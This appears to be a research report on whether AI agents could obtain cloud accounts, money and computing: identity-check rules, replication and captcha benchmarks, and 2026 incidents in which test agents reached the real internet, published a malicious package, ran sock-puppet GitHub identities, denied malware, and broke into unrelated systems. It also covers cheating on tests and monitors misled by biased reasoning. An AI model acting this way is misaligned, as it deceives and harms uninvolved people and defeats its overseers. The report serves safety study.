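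In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to collect customers' names, addresses, contact details, payment sources and IP addresses, and to verify the identity of foreign customers. The rule would have covered free trials and foreign resellers of American cloud services. It would also have required companies to report foreign customers training large AI models that could be used for cyberattacks.

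The proposed rule rested on two executive orders. President Trump revoked one of them, the Biden administration's order on AI, in January 2025. The department had not finished the rule by then, and the rule seems never to have taken effect. Even in force, it would have left a large gap, because the full check applied only to foreigners and a fraudster or an agent that passed for American could have avoided it.

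The US government has since focused more on controlling chips. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 requires rigorous know-your-customer checks for some exports of advanced chips, to stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. Exporters must also list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries when they apply for a licence.

A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use advanced chips to provide significant computing to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the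 rule is meant to stop such companies from getting around export controls by renting chips in other countries. Data centres that already serve these customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The rule is aimed at large customers. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 of them, more than 47 times the sixteen GPUs in the earlier example. An agent also has no headquarters, and the rule would not apply to it if it rented through an American shell company. The main effect on agents may be indirect, because data centres now have to find out who owns their large customers, and a shell company with no employees could find those questions hard to answer.

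AI companies can also check identities when no law requires it. Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that from 8 July 2026 it could ask some users for a government document and a photo or video of their face. According to Techzine, the change followed a US order blocking foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models. The company had no immediate way to tell who was foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The policy does not specify when Anthropic will ask for identification or what happens to users who refuse.

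The new checks cover Anthropic's free and paid consumer plans but not its business plans or its API, which lets programs use a model. An autonomous agent would usually need the API, and much of the alleged copying went through it. The company had said in February that it was tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most. That change probably affects agents more than the face checks do.

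Privacy is a serious objection to checking everyone's identity. A provider that stores passport scans and face measurements becomes a target for thieves, and people can't change their faces after a leak. The provider would also have a record of who uses AI and for what, which could endanger a dissident or a journalist's source. Checks cost money too, and small providers would find them harder to afford than Amazon would.

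A law in one country can also push customers to providers elsewhere. Bulletproof hosts in Russia would not obey an American identification rule, and customers will always be able to rent ordinary servers in another country. The US government has more control over GPUs because the most advanced ones depend on American technology, which lets it attach conditions to their sale abroad. The November rule tightens licensing for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand for fear that buyers there will pass the chips on. Conditions on new exports have much less effect on GPUs that are already in a small data centre or someone's home.

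A sensible compromise would be to require strong identification only from customers who want many GPUs. There are few of them, they already pay large bills, and an extra day of checking would barely inconvenience them. Most hobbyists and students would be unaffected, but an agent could still get small servers and most API access.

### How much an agent could get

To get a small server or modest use of somebody else's model, an agent could open a trial account, rent from a host that asks few questions, or pay a reseller. At least one of these would probably work, and none requires the persistence that Ho and Parks needed. The PurpleUrchin software opened accounts automatically years before AI agents could use a web browser.

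Getting enough GPUs for a large model is harder. An agent would have to pay in advance, steal a customer's account, or persuade a provider to extend credit, and the last two leave someone else with an unexpected bill. Ho's main AWS account lasted about three months, and Parks kept going for eight months by switching accounts. An agent could use that time to earn money or copy itself elsewhere, so slow billing is a weakness even if the provider eventually cuts off access.

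Splitting demand among many accounts works better for model access than for hardware. The reseller with 20,000 accounts could send each request through a different one, because a request doesn't depend on where the previous one went. A large model can't be spread across 20,000 free trials because its GPUs have to be close together, usually in one data centre, where a single company can see the whole order.

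These cases may understate how often customers with false names go undetected, since all of them were discovered. Ho and Parks left millions of dollars in unpaid bills, Storm-2139 made prohibited images, and the distillation accounts sent the same prompts repeatedly. A customer who gave a false name, paid on time and rented sixteen GPUs for legal-looking work would have shown none of these signs, and nobody knows how many such customers there are.

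## Laboratory tests of whether agents can pass sign-up and identity checks

In the fraud cases, people filled in the forms, told the lies or wrote the software that opened the accounts. Researchers can test whether an AI model could do this work alone, but they can't send it to a real bank under a false name without committing fraud, so they build imitations. An imitation cloud company might have a sign-up form, an identity check, a choice of servers and a payment page, all running on the researchers' own computers.

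Agents with internet access can do damage during a test. In the summer of 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking test with open internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* records that agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs.

Researchers also tend to test one skill at a time. Autonomous replication takes several steps in a row, from finding money to keeping a rented machine running. If a test covered the whole chain, a model that always got stuck at the identity check would score zero, and researchers would learn nothing about how it handles the later steps. Starting each test from a prepared position, such as an account that is already open, lets them see which skills are improving.

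### RepliBench

In 2023 Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, whose team later became METR, gave 12 tasks to four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* reports that they often failed even to open an account with an email provider.

AISI published a much larger set of tests in April 2025. For AISI's *RepliBench*, the researchers began with the outcome they were worried about, autonomous replication, and worked backwards to the skills a model would need. They arrived at four domains:

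- obtaining the model's weights, the large files of numbers that make up the model
- obtaining money or computing
- installing copies on new machines
- keeping control of those machines for a long time

The tests fall into 20 families, and those in the second domain are the most relevant to this subject. In one, the model must sign up for an imitation of AWS and pass simulated email and text message checks. In another, it must produce a picture of an invented identity card and a matching selfie that will fool a simple know-your-customer check. Other tasks include setting up a Bitcoin wallet, sending a payment and persuading simulated people to hand over money. AISI gives the number of individual tasks as 86 in one place and 65 in another. It tested seven models and charted the results of the best five.

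AISI's main measure was whether a model passed a task at least once in ten tries. A model can score above 50% on this measure while failing 93% of its tries. If it has a 7% chance of passing each try, its chance of failing all ten is 0.93^10, or about 48%, so its chance of passing at least once is about 52%.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of 9. The models were good at tasks with a clear interface, such as navigating computing providers' websites, choosing servers of a suitable size and handling cryptocurrency, but they failed completely at the identity check.

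How much an agent gains from ten tries depends on the consequences of failing. If it passed 7% of sign-ups and needed a new American phone code for each attempt, it would spend about $3.70 on codes per account opened, which the agent with $32 a week to spare could afford. Repeated failures are riskier at an identity check, where the company may recognise the face or the document.

The identity test also differs from the market because the model had to make the forgery itself, while a VerifTools customer paid about $6 for a finished image. The models often drew cards too crude to fool anyone. This shows that models in early 2025 were bad at forgery, but it does not establish that an agent with a few dollars to spend would have failed. That agent would still have needed a selfie matching the bought image, which the test also required. AISI expected scores to rise substantially because better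 image generators had come out since it ran the tests.

### Replication scores since then

Scores on these tests have risen quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers 11 of the 20 RepliBench families. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from the summer of 2025 succeeded more than 60%. These are average success rates on a subset of the families, so they can't be compared directly with the earlier count of 15 out of 20.

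The best scores in the third quarter of 2025 were 80% for obtaining weights, 84% for obtaining compute, 46% for installing copies and 70% for keeping control of machines. Multiplying these gives about a 22% chance of completing all four steps in a row. This figure is only illustrative, because the scores may come from different models and a real agent could retry a failed step. But it shows how a model can do well on most of the steps and still usually fail to complete all four.

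The 84% figure is the most relevant to gray markets, but it covers the whole domain, so we can't tell from it whether models had become any better at identity checks. Much stronger models have come out since AISI ran these tests, so an agent today would probably score higher.

Other tests of replication mostly leave out the sign-up. *SOCK* (2025) tested eight models on replication tasks in a controlled command line, and 26 of the 40 model-task pairs succeeded. Live in the Future, an online publication, reports that in 2026 tests by the research group Palisade, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time and GPT-5.4 33%, compared with about 6% for Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025. The Claude and GPT models installed a copy of Qwen, which anyone can download, rather than their own weights. These results are good evidence that AI agents have become better at installing models on other machines,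 but an agent that has to rent the machine still needs an account.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also assesses the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. An agent inside one of these companies could try to run copies of itself on that company's computers, where it would not have to open an account with an outside provider.

### Captchas

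Captchas are easier to test than identity checks because a researcher can put the puzzles on a private web page. *Open CaptchaWorld* (May 2025) tested people and AI models on 20 modern types of captcha. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles, and every model scored far lower. OpenAI's o3 did best among the models. The most expensive model cost $94.60 to test and solved 5%.

Specialised software did better in the same year. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) reports that Halligan, a solver built around GPT-4o, solved 60.7% of puzzles across 26 types. Each solution cost 2.4 cents, at least six times what human solving services charge.

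General models seem to have caught up with specialised CAPTCHA solvers by early 2026. In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average score on 26 types of real-world CAPTCHA, ahead of both Halligan and the researchers' own specially trained models. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026), Liu, Luo and colleagues found that leading models passed several existing puzzles 80% to 100% of the time. Salman and Bicakci reached 85.4% accuracy on images like those in Google's reCAPTCHA with a small model that runs on the user's own computer.

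These figures come mostly from tests that score only the final answer. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, June 2026) tested eight models on ten types of captcha. It surrounded some puzzles with distracting content, included harder versions of five types, and for eight types also checked how the model had reached its answer. The table gives success rates for the five leading models.

| Model | Plain page | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Solving process also checked |
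|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 79% | 62% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 66% | 24% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 70% | 37% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 58% | 49% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 26% | 6% | 5% |

For the last column, Song and colleagues recorded the model's clicks and drags and rejected a correct answer if the actions did not fit the puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 88% of puzzles of the same eight types when only the answer counted. On a puzzle about restoring scrambled tiles, its success rate fell from 96.5% to zero. Many real websites also track visitors' behavior, so the last column is probably a better guide to them than the first. Commercial bot detection can also use evidence that the benchmark leaves out, such as the visitor's network address.

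The best models are also expensive. An agent that has to cover its own costs might have to use a cheaper model such as MiniMax-M2.7, a later version of the model that costs about a dollar an hour in the earlier example. MiniMax-M2.7 solved 20% of the puzzles on a plain page and 2.5% when Song and colleagues checked the process. An agent with little money may therefore have more use for a captcha-solving service than the best models' scores suggest.

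Researchers can still design puzzles that people find easy and models find hard. Liu and colleagues created 27 new types, and people solved 98.8% of the puzzles while the best model solved 5.9%. However, they had chosen these types by testing candidates on people and models and keeping those that only people could solve, so a model with different weaknesses might do much better. *CaptchaAgent* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) found that agents still had a lot of trouble with exact counting, judging continuous shapes and positions, and doing things in the right order.

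Even a low success rate can be enough if a website allows many tries. An agent with a 24% chance of passing each time would pass at least once in ten tries 94% of the time. With a 5.9% chance, it would do so 46% of the time. These figures assume every puzzle is equally hard, which isn't true. For example, if Claude Opus 4.6's success rate on the scrambled tiles really was zero, ten more tries would not have helped. A website can also block a visitor after a few failures.

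Captchas still slow agents down and sometimes stop them. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) describes a real incident in which one of Anthropic's most powerful models spent so long looking for the odd shape out that the puzzle expired. But captchas are a weak barrier to an agent with money, which can buy the answer for less than half a cent.

### Why a pass may not carry over to real companies

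Simulated services are usually simpler than the real ones they imitate. A real cloud company can link a new customer to a banned one, and its staff change the checks when fraudsters get past them. AISI describes its tasks as simplified versions of the real actions and warns that success in them does not guarantee success in the real world.

A sign-up test also ends too early, because it counts a success once the model has an account, while a platform can keep reviewing that account for weeks. In the NATO purchases, Facebook and Bluesky immediately suspended automatically registered accounts. A mock platform that didn't suspend accounts would have counted them all as successes. A more useful test would have a simulated fraud team review the accounts for a month, then measure the cost per surviving account.

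Some researchers have tested agents on real services with permission. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, put its privacy policy online and submitted it to Apple's App Store. Apple decided on the submission ten days later, and the app is now available in the store. The agent needed human help five times, partly because Apple blocks software from clicking on the windows used for two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

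The researchers did not count the two-factor block against the agent, which is fair for testing whether it can build and publish an app. But the block matters for judging whether an agent could do this without permission. The researchers had also supplied the Apple developer account, so the agent never had to get one. An imitation App Store could easily have left out the block, which would have made the agent look more independent than it was.

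Models may also pass these tests by cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models AISI checked cheated on hacking tasks, and most would not admit it when asked. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes METR's finding that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. In a sign-up test, a model might exploit a flaw in the imitation bank's software to mark itself as verified. That would be worrying, but it would not show that the model could fool a real identity check. Evaluators therefore need to read the record of the model's actions before they can interpret its score.

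### Why a failure may not rule out the ability

Models sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to their ability. AISI saw models claim to have finished a task without doing anything, give up early despite instructions not to, and skip parts that seemed ethically dubious. A model with different training, or the same model with its tendency to refuse removed, might have carried out those parts.

The software around the model also affects how well an agent performs. AISI found in late 2024 that the best agent software raised the average success rate on a programming benchmark by almost 40% over a basic setup. It acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do. Someone who spent months adapting an agent to sign-up forms would probably get better results than an evaluator with dozens of other tests to run.

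A simulated check can also be harder than a real one because it gives the agent fewer ways to pass. The RepliBench identity test measures forgery and leaves out buying a verified account or paying a person to pass the check. For an agent with money, the more relevant skills may be finding a seller, judging whether the seller is honest and limiting the loss if the purchase doesn't work.

AISI saw some models notice that a RepliBench environment was simulated and then refuse to continue, which lowers their scores. Noticing a test could in principle also raise scores, if a model is more willing to forge an identity card because it knows that no real bank will receive it. AISI later used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its tests for signs that models were deliberately doing badly. The monitor found no model reasoning openly about doing so, but in a few cases models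 noticed the evaluation and acted differently.

More realistic tests might make models less likely to notice that they are being tested, though it is hard to tell from what a model writes. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 showed less unprompted awareness of being tested than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Opus 4.5 may have noticed the tests less often, or it may have mentioned them less often. The most realistic test environment is the real internet, where an agent's mistakes can hurt people.

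### Ability and inclination

Most of these tests give the model its goal, so a pass shows what it can do when somebody asks. Kinniment and colleagues also overrode refusals. When an agent wrote that it could not complete a task, the person supervising it replaced that sentence with one in which the agent agreed to make a plan. The supervisor did this ten times in one run of a phishing task. This is a sensible way to measure ability, but it deliberately removes evidence about whether the agent is inclined to do the task.

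AISI notes that a perfect score on its RepliBench benchmark would not mean that a model would try to replicate spontaneously. In December 2025, AISI reported no evidence of models doing so.

Testing whether an agent is inclined to buy accounts requires a different experiment. Researchers could give an agent an ordinary job that requires an account, have the imitation platform reject its honest application, and include a seller of ready-made accounts in the search results. The agent could report the problem, give up or buy an account. If nobody had mentioned the seller or asked the agent to get an account by any means, a purchase would be evidence of inclination as well as ability. Nobody seems to have published a test like this.

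## Incidents in which AI agents tried to get accounts, money or computing

In the summer of 2026, AI agents in two sets of security tests tried to get accounts on the real internet without permission. One agent spent hours looking for an email address, a phone number and money so that it could publish malicious software. Another invented several people to persuade a programmer to accept malicious code. Nobody had told the agents to do these things, so the incidents are some evidence that agents are inclined to act this way, as well as able to.

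Both agents ran on Claude Mythos 5 and were doing capture-the-flag exercises. In these exercises, testers hide a piece of secret data (the flag) on a simulated network, and the agent has to break in and retrieve it.

### The malicious package

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents the search found. Anthropic found a fourth in August.

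The incident most relevant to gray markets began on a simulated network built by Irregular, a testing partner. Mythos 5 was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. By its 30th action (one use of a tool, such as running a command or loading a web page), it had reached the real internet with credentials it found in the exercise.

The agent found setup instructions for new programmers at the fictional target company. The instructions called for a package from PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software, but no package of that name existed. The agent decided to publish one containing malicious code and wait for a simulated employee to install it. It needed a PyPI account to publish the package.

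### What each barrier cost the agent

The table shows the agent's steps from email address to phone number to money, based on the timeline in Anthropic's September reassessment. The whole run took 1,881 actions.

| What the agent needed | When it looked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | Actions 85–300 | It tried many providers but needed a phone number |
| Phone number | Actions 300–560 | It found no free number it could use |
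| Money | Briefly, during actions 300–560 | Every attempt to pay failed |
| PyPI account | By about action 1,395 | It registered with an address from a free email provider |

The first search for an email address took about 215 actions, and the search for a phone number and money took about 260. The timeline has no entry for the next 835 or so actions, but Anthropic reports that the agent spent most of the session trying to get the package uploaded. The agent took more than 1,300 actions between deciding to publish the package and first uploading it.

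The agent never found a way to pay. It tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency to spend. On one checkout page it entered a test card number, which programmers use to test payment software and which can't make real purchases. It also raised the possibility that a cryptocurrency payment page might have a button for simulating a payment. These methods could only work in a simulation, so their failure is weak evidence about how well a model could raise money if it seriously tried.

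The sums involved were probably tiny, but the agent had no way to pay them. An American phone code cost 26 cents on average. An automated reading of the model's internal activity at the checkout page mentions a button to pay one dollar, though such readings can be wrong. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so at an even pace the search for a phone number and money would have taken between 1.4 and 4.7 hours. Over that time, even the cheap model in the earlier example, at a dollar an hour, would have cost several times as much as a phone code.

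This was the closest either agent came to buying something that gray markets sell. The seller may have been an SMS verification service or an ordinary phone company.

The email requirement was the barrier the agent got past. PyPI blocks some providers of temporary email addresses, but the agent eventually found a free provider that PyPI had not blocked. The email check was only as strict as the loosest provider PyPI accepted. If PyPI had asked for a phone number directly, it would probably have stopped this agent, but not an agent with 26 cents to spend.

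A stricter identity check might also have stopped the model. Anthropic's researchers later replayed the run up to action 81 and questioned the model, which answered that it would abort if it met genuine-looking identity verification. But this is only one answer, and at the same point in the original run the model wrote that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet" and carried on.

The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's automatic defences removed it. In that time, 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the agent used them to get into the company's live database.

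### What the agent believed

In July, Anthropic judged that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, and such exercises often include realistic details, so Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for the model to treat what it found as part of the exercise. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong. It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. Even in July, Anthropic thought the model had gone further than it should have.

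By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It now faulted the model for biased reasoning (reading evidence selectively to justify one's actions) and recklessness (continuing a task even when that could cause harm).

Several experiments led to this change. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly labelled only 1% that way during the run. They also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, the model acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that they might. By action 250, when it was working through email providers, the figure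 had dropped to about 15%, and later fell to nearly zero.

In another experiment, the researchers edited the record to make the internet look more obviously real and let the model continue from there. Just before the agent committed to its plan, the edits raised the share of trials in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of trials, about the same as without the edits. Stating outright that the machine was on the public internet stopped the agent from publishing by the original route, but it still looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of trials.

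The payment attempts fit the July interpretation better, since a model that thought the checkout page was real would not expect a test card to work. But it had nothing to lose by trying one, so it need not have been sure the page was simulated. Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal activity gave weak hints of unspoken doubt. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its surroundings simulated, there were signs that it registered something as real. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

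The September interpretation has better support because it is based on what the model did under changed conditions as well as on the model's own explanations. The July interpretation is still right that the tests' operators could have prevented the harm. Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and Anthropic's employees.

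In one of the experiments, researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. If an operator forbids buying accounts at the start of a long job, the agent may therefore be much less likely to obey by the time it gets stuck at a sign-up form. However, the agent in these trials was already pursuing its plan when it read the reminder, and a rule that it read before making a plan might work better.

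### Agents that broke in instead

In Anthropic's other incidents, the agents got access by breaking into systems. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic reports that the agents in its first three incidents used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and found no complex flaws.

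An internal research model at Anthropic went furthest towards getting computing. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, so the model scanned about 9,000 other targets. It broke into machines and cloud accounts belonging to unrelated organisations and put a remote-control script on one machine. Breaking in took the place of opening a cloud account and required no phone, payment card or false name.

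The model used this access to look for the flag. It eventually recognised a real company's name and stopped. That may have been luck, since it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the trials that replayed the run from that point. Anthropic found no case in which Claude copied itself.

The model had no approved way to give up on the exercise. When researchers replayed the run with instructions for ending a broken task without penalty, it quit in every trial within four turns of finding that its target was gone. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. An agent that could report a failed sign-up and stop might have less reason to try another way to get an account, although nobody has tested this on sign-ups.

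### False identities on GitHub

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents also took unauthorised actions during an AISI hacking test that gave them open internet access. The testers had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included unauthorised actions.

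Most of these actions came from one agent that tried to get malicious code into a public GitHub project, which it had mistaken for part of the exercise. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that coincidental matches of keywords and internet addresses led the agent to two developers who had nothing to do with the test.

Willison (2026), a blogger, reproduces parts of AISI's technical report that show how the agent used its false identities. The agent opened a GitHub account, proposed a change to the project's code and said it had reviewed the change itself. Under invented names, it emailed the project's two maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. When somebody publicly warned that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. It then posed as an independent reviewer on a second account to support the denial, and thanked that account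 from the first one. The model's reasoning shows that it timed the second comment so the two would not look coordinated.

The second account was a sock puppet. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agent told a real maintainer in its defense, "I don't think your warning is fair". It also edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

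A human maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected malware had also opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but thought the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases because it depended on people being alert.

This incident is the closest thing to a real test of the argument that an agent might use false accounts to persuade one useful person. The attempt failed, but it was a single attempt, and someone had already warned publicly about the malware. The accounts were also new. Gray markets could supply an account with years of ordinary programming activity, which might have been more convincing as a reviewer, though the maintainer could still have read the code.

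Neither AISI nor Anthropic reports that an agent bought an account in these incidents. On GitHub the agent could open its own, as the PurpleUrchin group's software had done in bulk in 2022. This suggests that agents will have little reason to buy accounts on platforms where signing up is easy, unless they need accounts with a history or lose accounts faster than they can open them.

### Accounts that agents shared

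One of AISI's agents left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It included instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. The agent that attacked the software project also left a false message, disguised as a bot's, telling the next agent that the maintainers had approved the malicious code.

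The agents probably found one another's messages easily because they were working on the same challenge and searching for similar things. Copies of an agent working on unrelated tasks might never find one another. In Anthropic's incidents, each agent worked alone.

Sharing would reduce the number of accounts a group of agents had to buy. If ten agents shared an account that cost $80, each agent's share would be $8. But they would all lose access once the platform closed the account, and its activity would link them to one another. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that GitHub suspended the account the agent had created and worked with AISI to remove what the agent had left behind.

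AISI's security team discovered the activity on 28 July, when general monitoring flagged data leaving through the anonymity network Tor. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Some of the unauthorised behaviour had gone unnoticed for up to three days because nobody was monitoring the agents' actions as they happened.

### The October investigations

AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the British incident on 23 October. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes the model's behaviour as severe overreach and dishonesty.

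In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, an analysis for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the run without using the real internet. During long tasks, software periodically replaces an agent's record of its work with a summary. The researchers edited a summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer.

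After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with 16 edits, it continued the attack in every trial. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they answered that the attack would cause real harm.

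The models' answers and actions may differ because a direct question draws attention to possible harm, while an agent busy with a long task may never consider it. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that the models understood the harm and didn't care. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with attacks included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The gap also depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

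When Mythos 5 did give reasons, they were often bad. The maintainer's project included a file of instructions for Claude, and the model often inferred from this that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file. Every invalid argument the researchers identified favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which is what we would expect from motivated reasoning but not from random mistakes.

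The trials were simulations, so a model that called its surroundings simulated was correct. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra from this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often. They suspect the newer Opus 5.5, which did not attack, may have behaved better partly because it realised someone might be testing its alignment. They still recommend treating bad behaviour in simulations as important evidence, because Mythos 5 had also called the real internet a simulation.

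Biased reasoning also makes agents harder to monitor. Anthropic tested its new monitors on its own incidents. One type, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the malicious package because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably. A monitor for unauthorised purchases would probably also work better if it checked what the agent tried to buy instead of relying on the agent's explanation.

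Some people think the testers' choices explain most of the British incident. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no hacking filters attacked real targets. The British incident seems unlikely to have been a stunt, because AISI is a government body and GitHub confirmed that some of the agent's actions broke its terms of service. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools.

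AISI agrees that its test design was partly responsible. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without leaving the permitted network. The agents also weren't specifically told not to use the internet this way or deceive people. But the mistake doesn't fully explain what the agents did, because they also went beyond the exercise in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it as intended.

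### Whether agents would do this in ordinary use

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack. A hacking exercise rewards finding unexpected ways into other people's systems, and its targets are normally fictional. An agent booking travel or running an online shop has less reason to think its task involves deception.

The models also ran without some of the safeguards in Anthropic's public products. The company found that the hacking filters in Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. However, those filters detect cyberattacks, and opening an email account or paying for a phone code is not a cyberattack. An agent that bought an account for an ordinary business task might never trigger them.

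Two milder incidents, neither involving a gray market, suggest that models can break rules in pursuit of a goal without a hacking exercise to encourage them. In a business simulation, Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices with competitors, although it had previously called the practice unethical. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, used low-level access to running programs to search for a user's credentials.

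Serious incidents seem to be rare. Anthropic extended its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. But the search might not have counted less serious acts, such as opening one account under an invented name, and an agent in a sealed environment cannot do even that.

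Newer models appear to behave better. In a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going out of scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The 30% figure may therefore overstate what they would do on the real internet.

In every incident, the agent was pursuing the goal people had given it, which supports the argument that an agent may seek accounts and money when its task seems to require them. The incidents are not evidence that today's agents seek them to keep themselves running, and Anthropic saw no sign of that in its four incidents.

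Anthropic's package incident also doesn't show what Mythos 5 would have done with a working payment card. It might have paid for a phone number at about action 300 and published the package over a thousand actions sooner. An agent doing paid work for a business may well have such a card, so it would not face the most effective barrier in this incident.

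## What enforcement has done to supply, prices and account survival

An agent could buy an account and find that the platform had already suspended it. Platforms delete accounts so that fewer purchases are worth anything. Police, courts and lawmakers go after the sellers, which should make the goods scarcer and more expensive. Researchers can test whether either approach works by buying accounts before and after a crackdown and comparing them. The two best studies of this kind are more than ten years old.

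### The Twitter suspensions of 2013

For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission. They spent more than $5,000, according to Krebs on Security (2013). The median price was 4 cents an account, and sellers delivered 70% of orders within a day.

At that point, Twitter mostly suspended accounts that were already sending spam, so sellers' unused accounts were fairly safe. Twitter eventually suspended only 8% of the accounts that the researchers bought and left unused. Sellers could build up large stocks, and the median account was 31 days old when the researchers bought it.

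The researchers then built a detector based on traits shared by accounts from the same seller. It recognised 95% of the accounts they had bought. Twitter ran it on every account registered since March 2012 and suspended several million. Only 0.08% of the suspended accounts asked for reinstatement, and 93% of those requests came from fraudulent accounts. From this the researchers estimated an error rate equivalent to about 58 real users per million suspensions. The true rate may be higher, because some real users probably gave up without appealing.

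Right after the last suspensions, the researchers placed 16 orders with the ten sellers they thought had the largest stocks. Twitter had already suspended 90% of the 14,067 accounts that arrived. One seller complained that everybody's stock had gone, and another temporarily stopped selling Twitter accounts. Two weeks later the researchers bought 6,879 more accounts, and 54% were already suspended when they arrived. Sellers had started making new accounts, and Twitter had not yet built the detector into its sign-up process.

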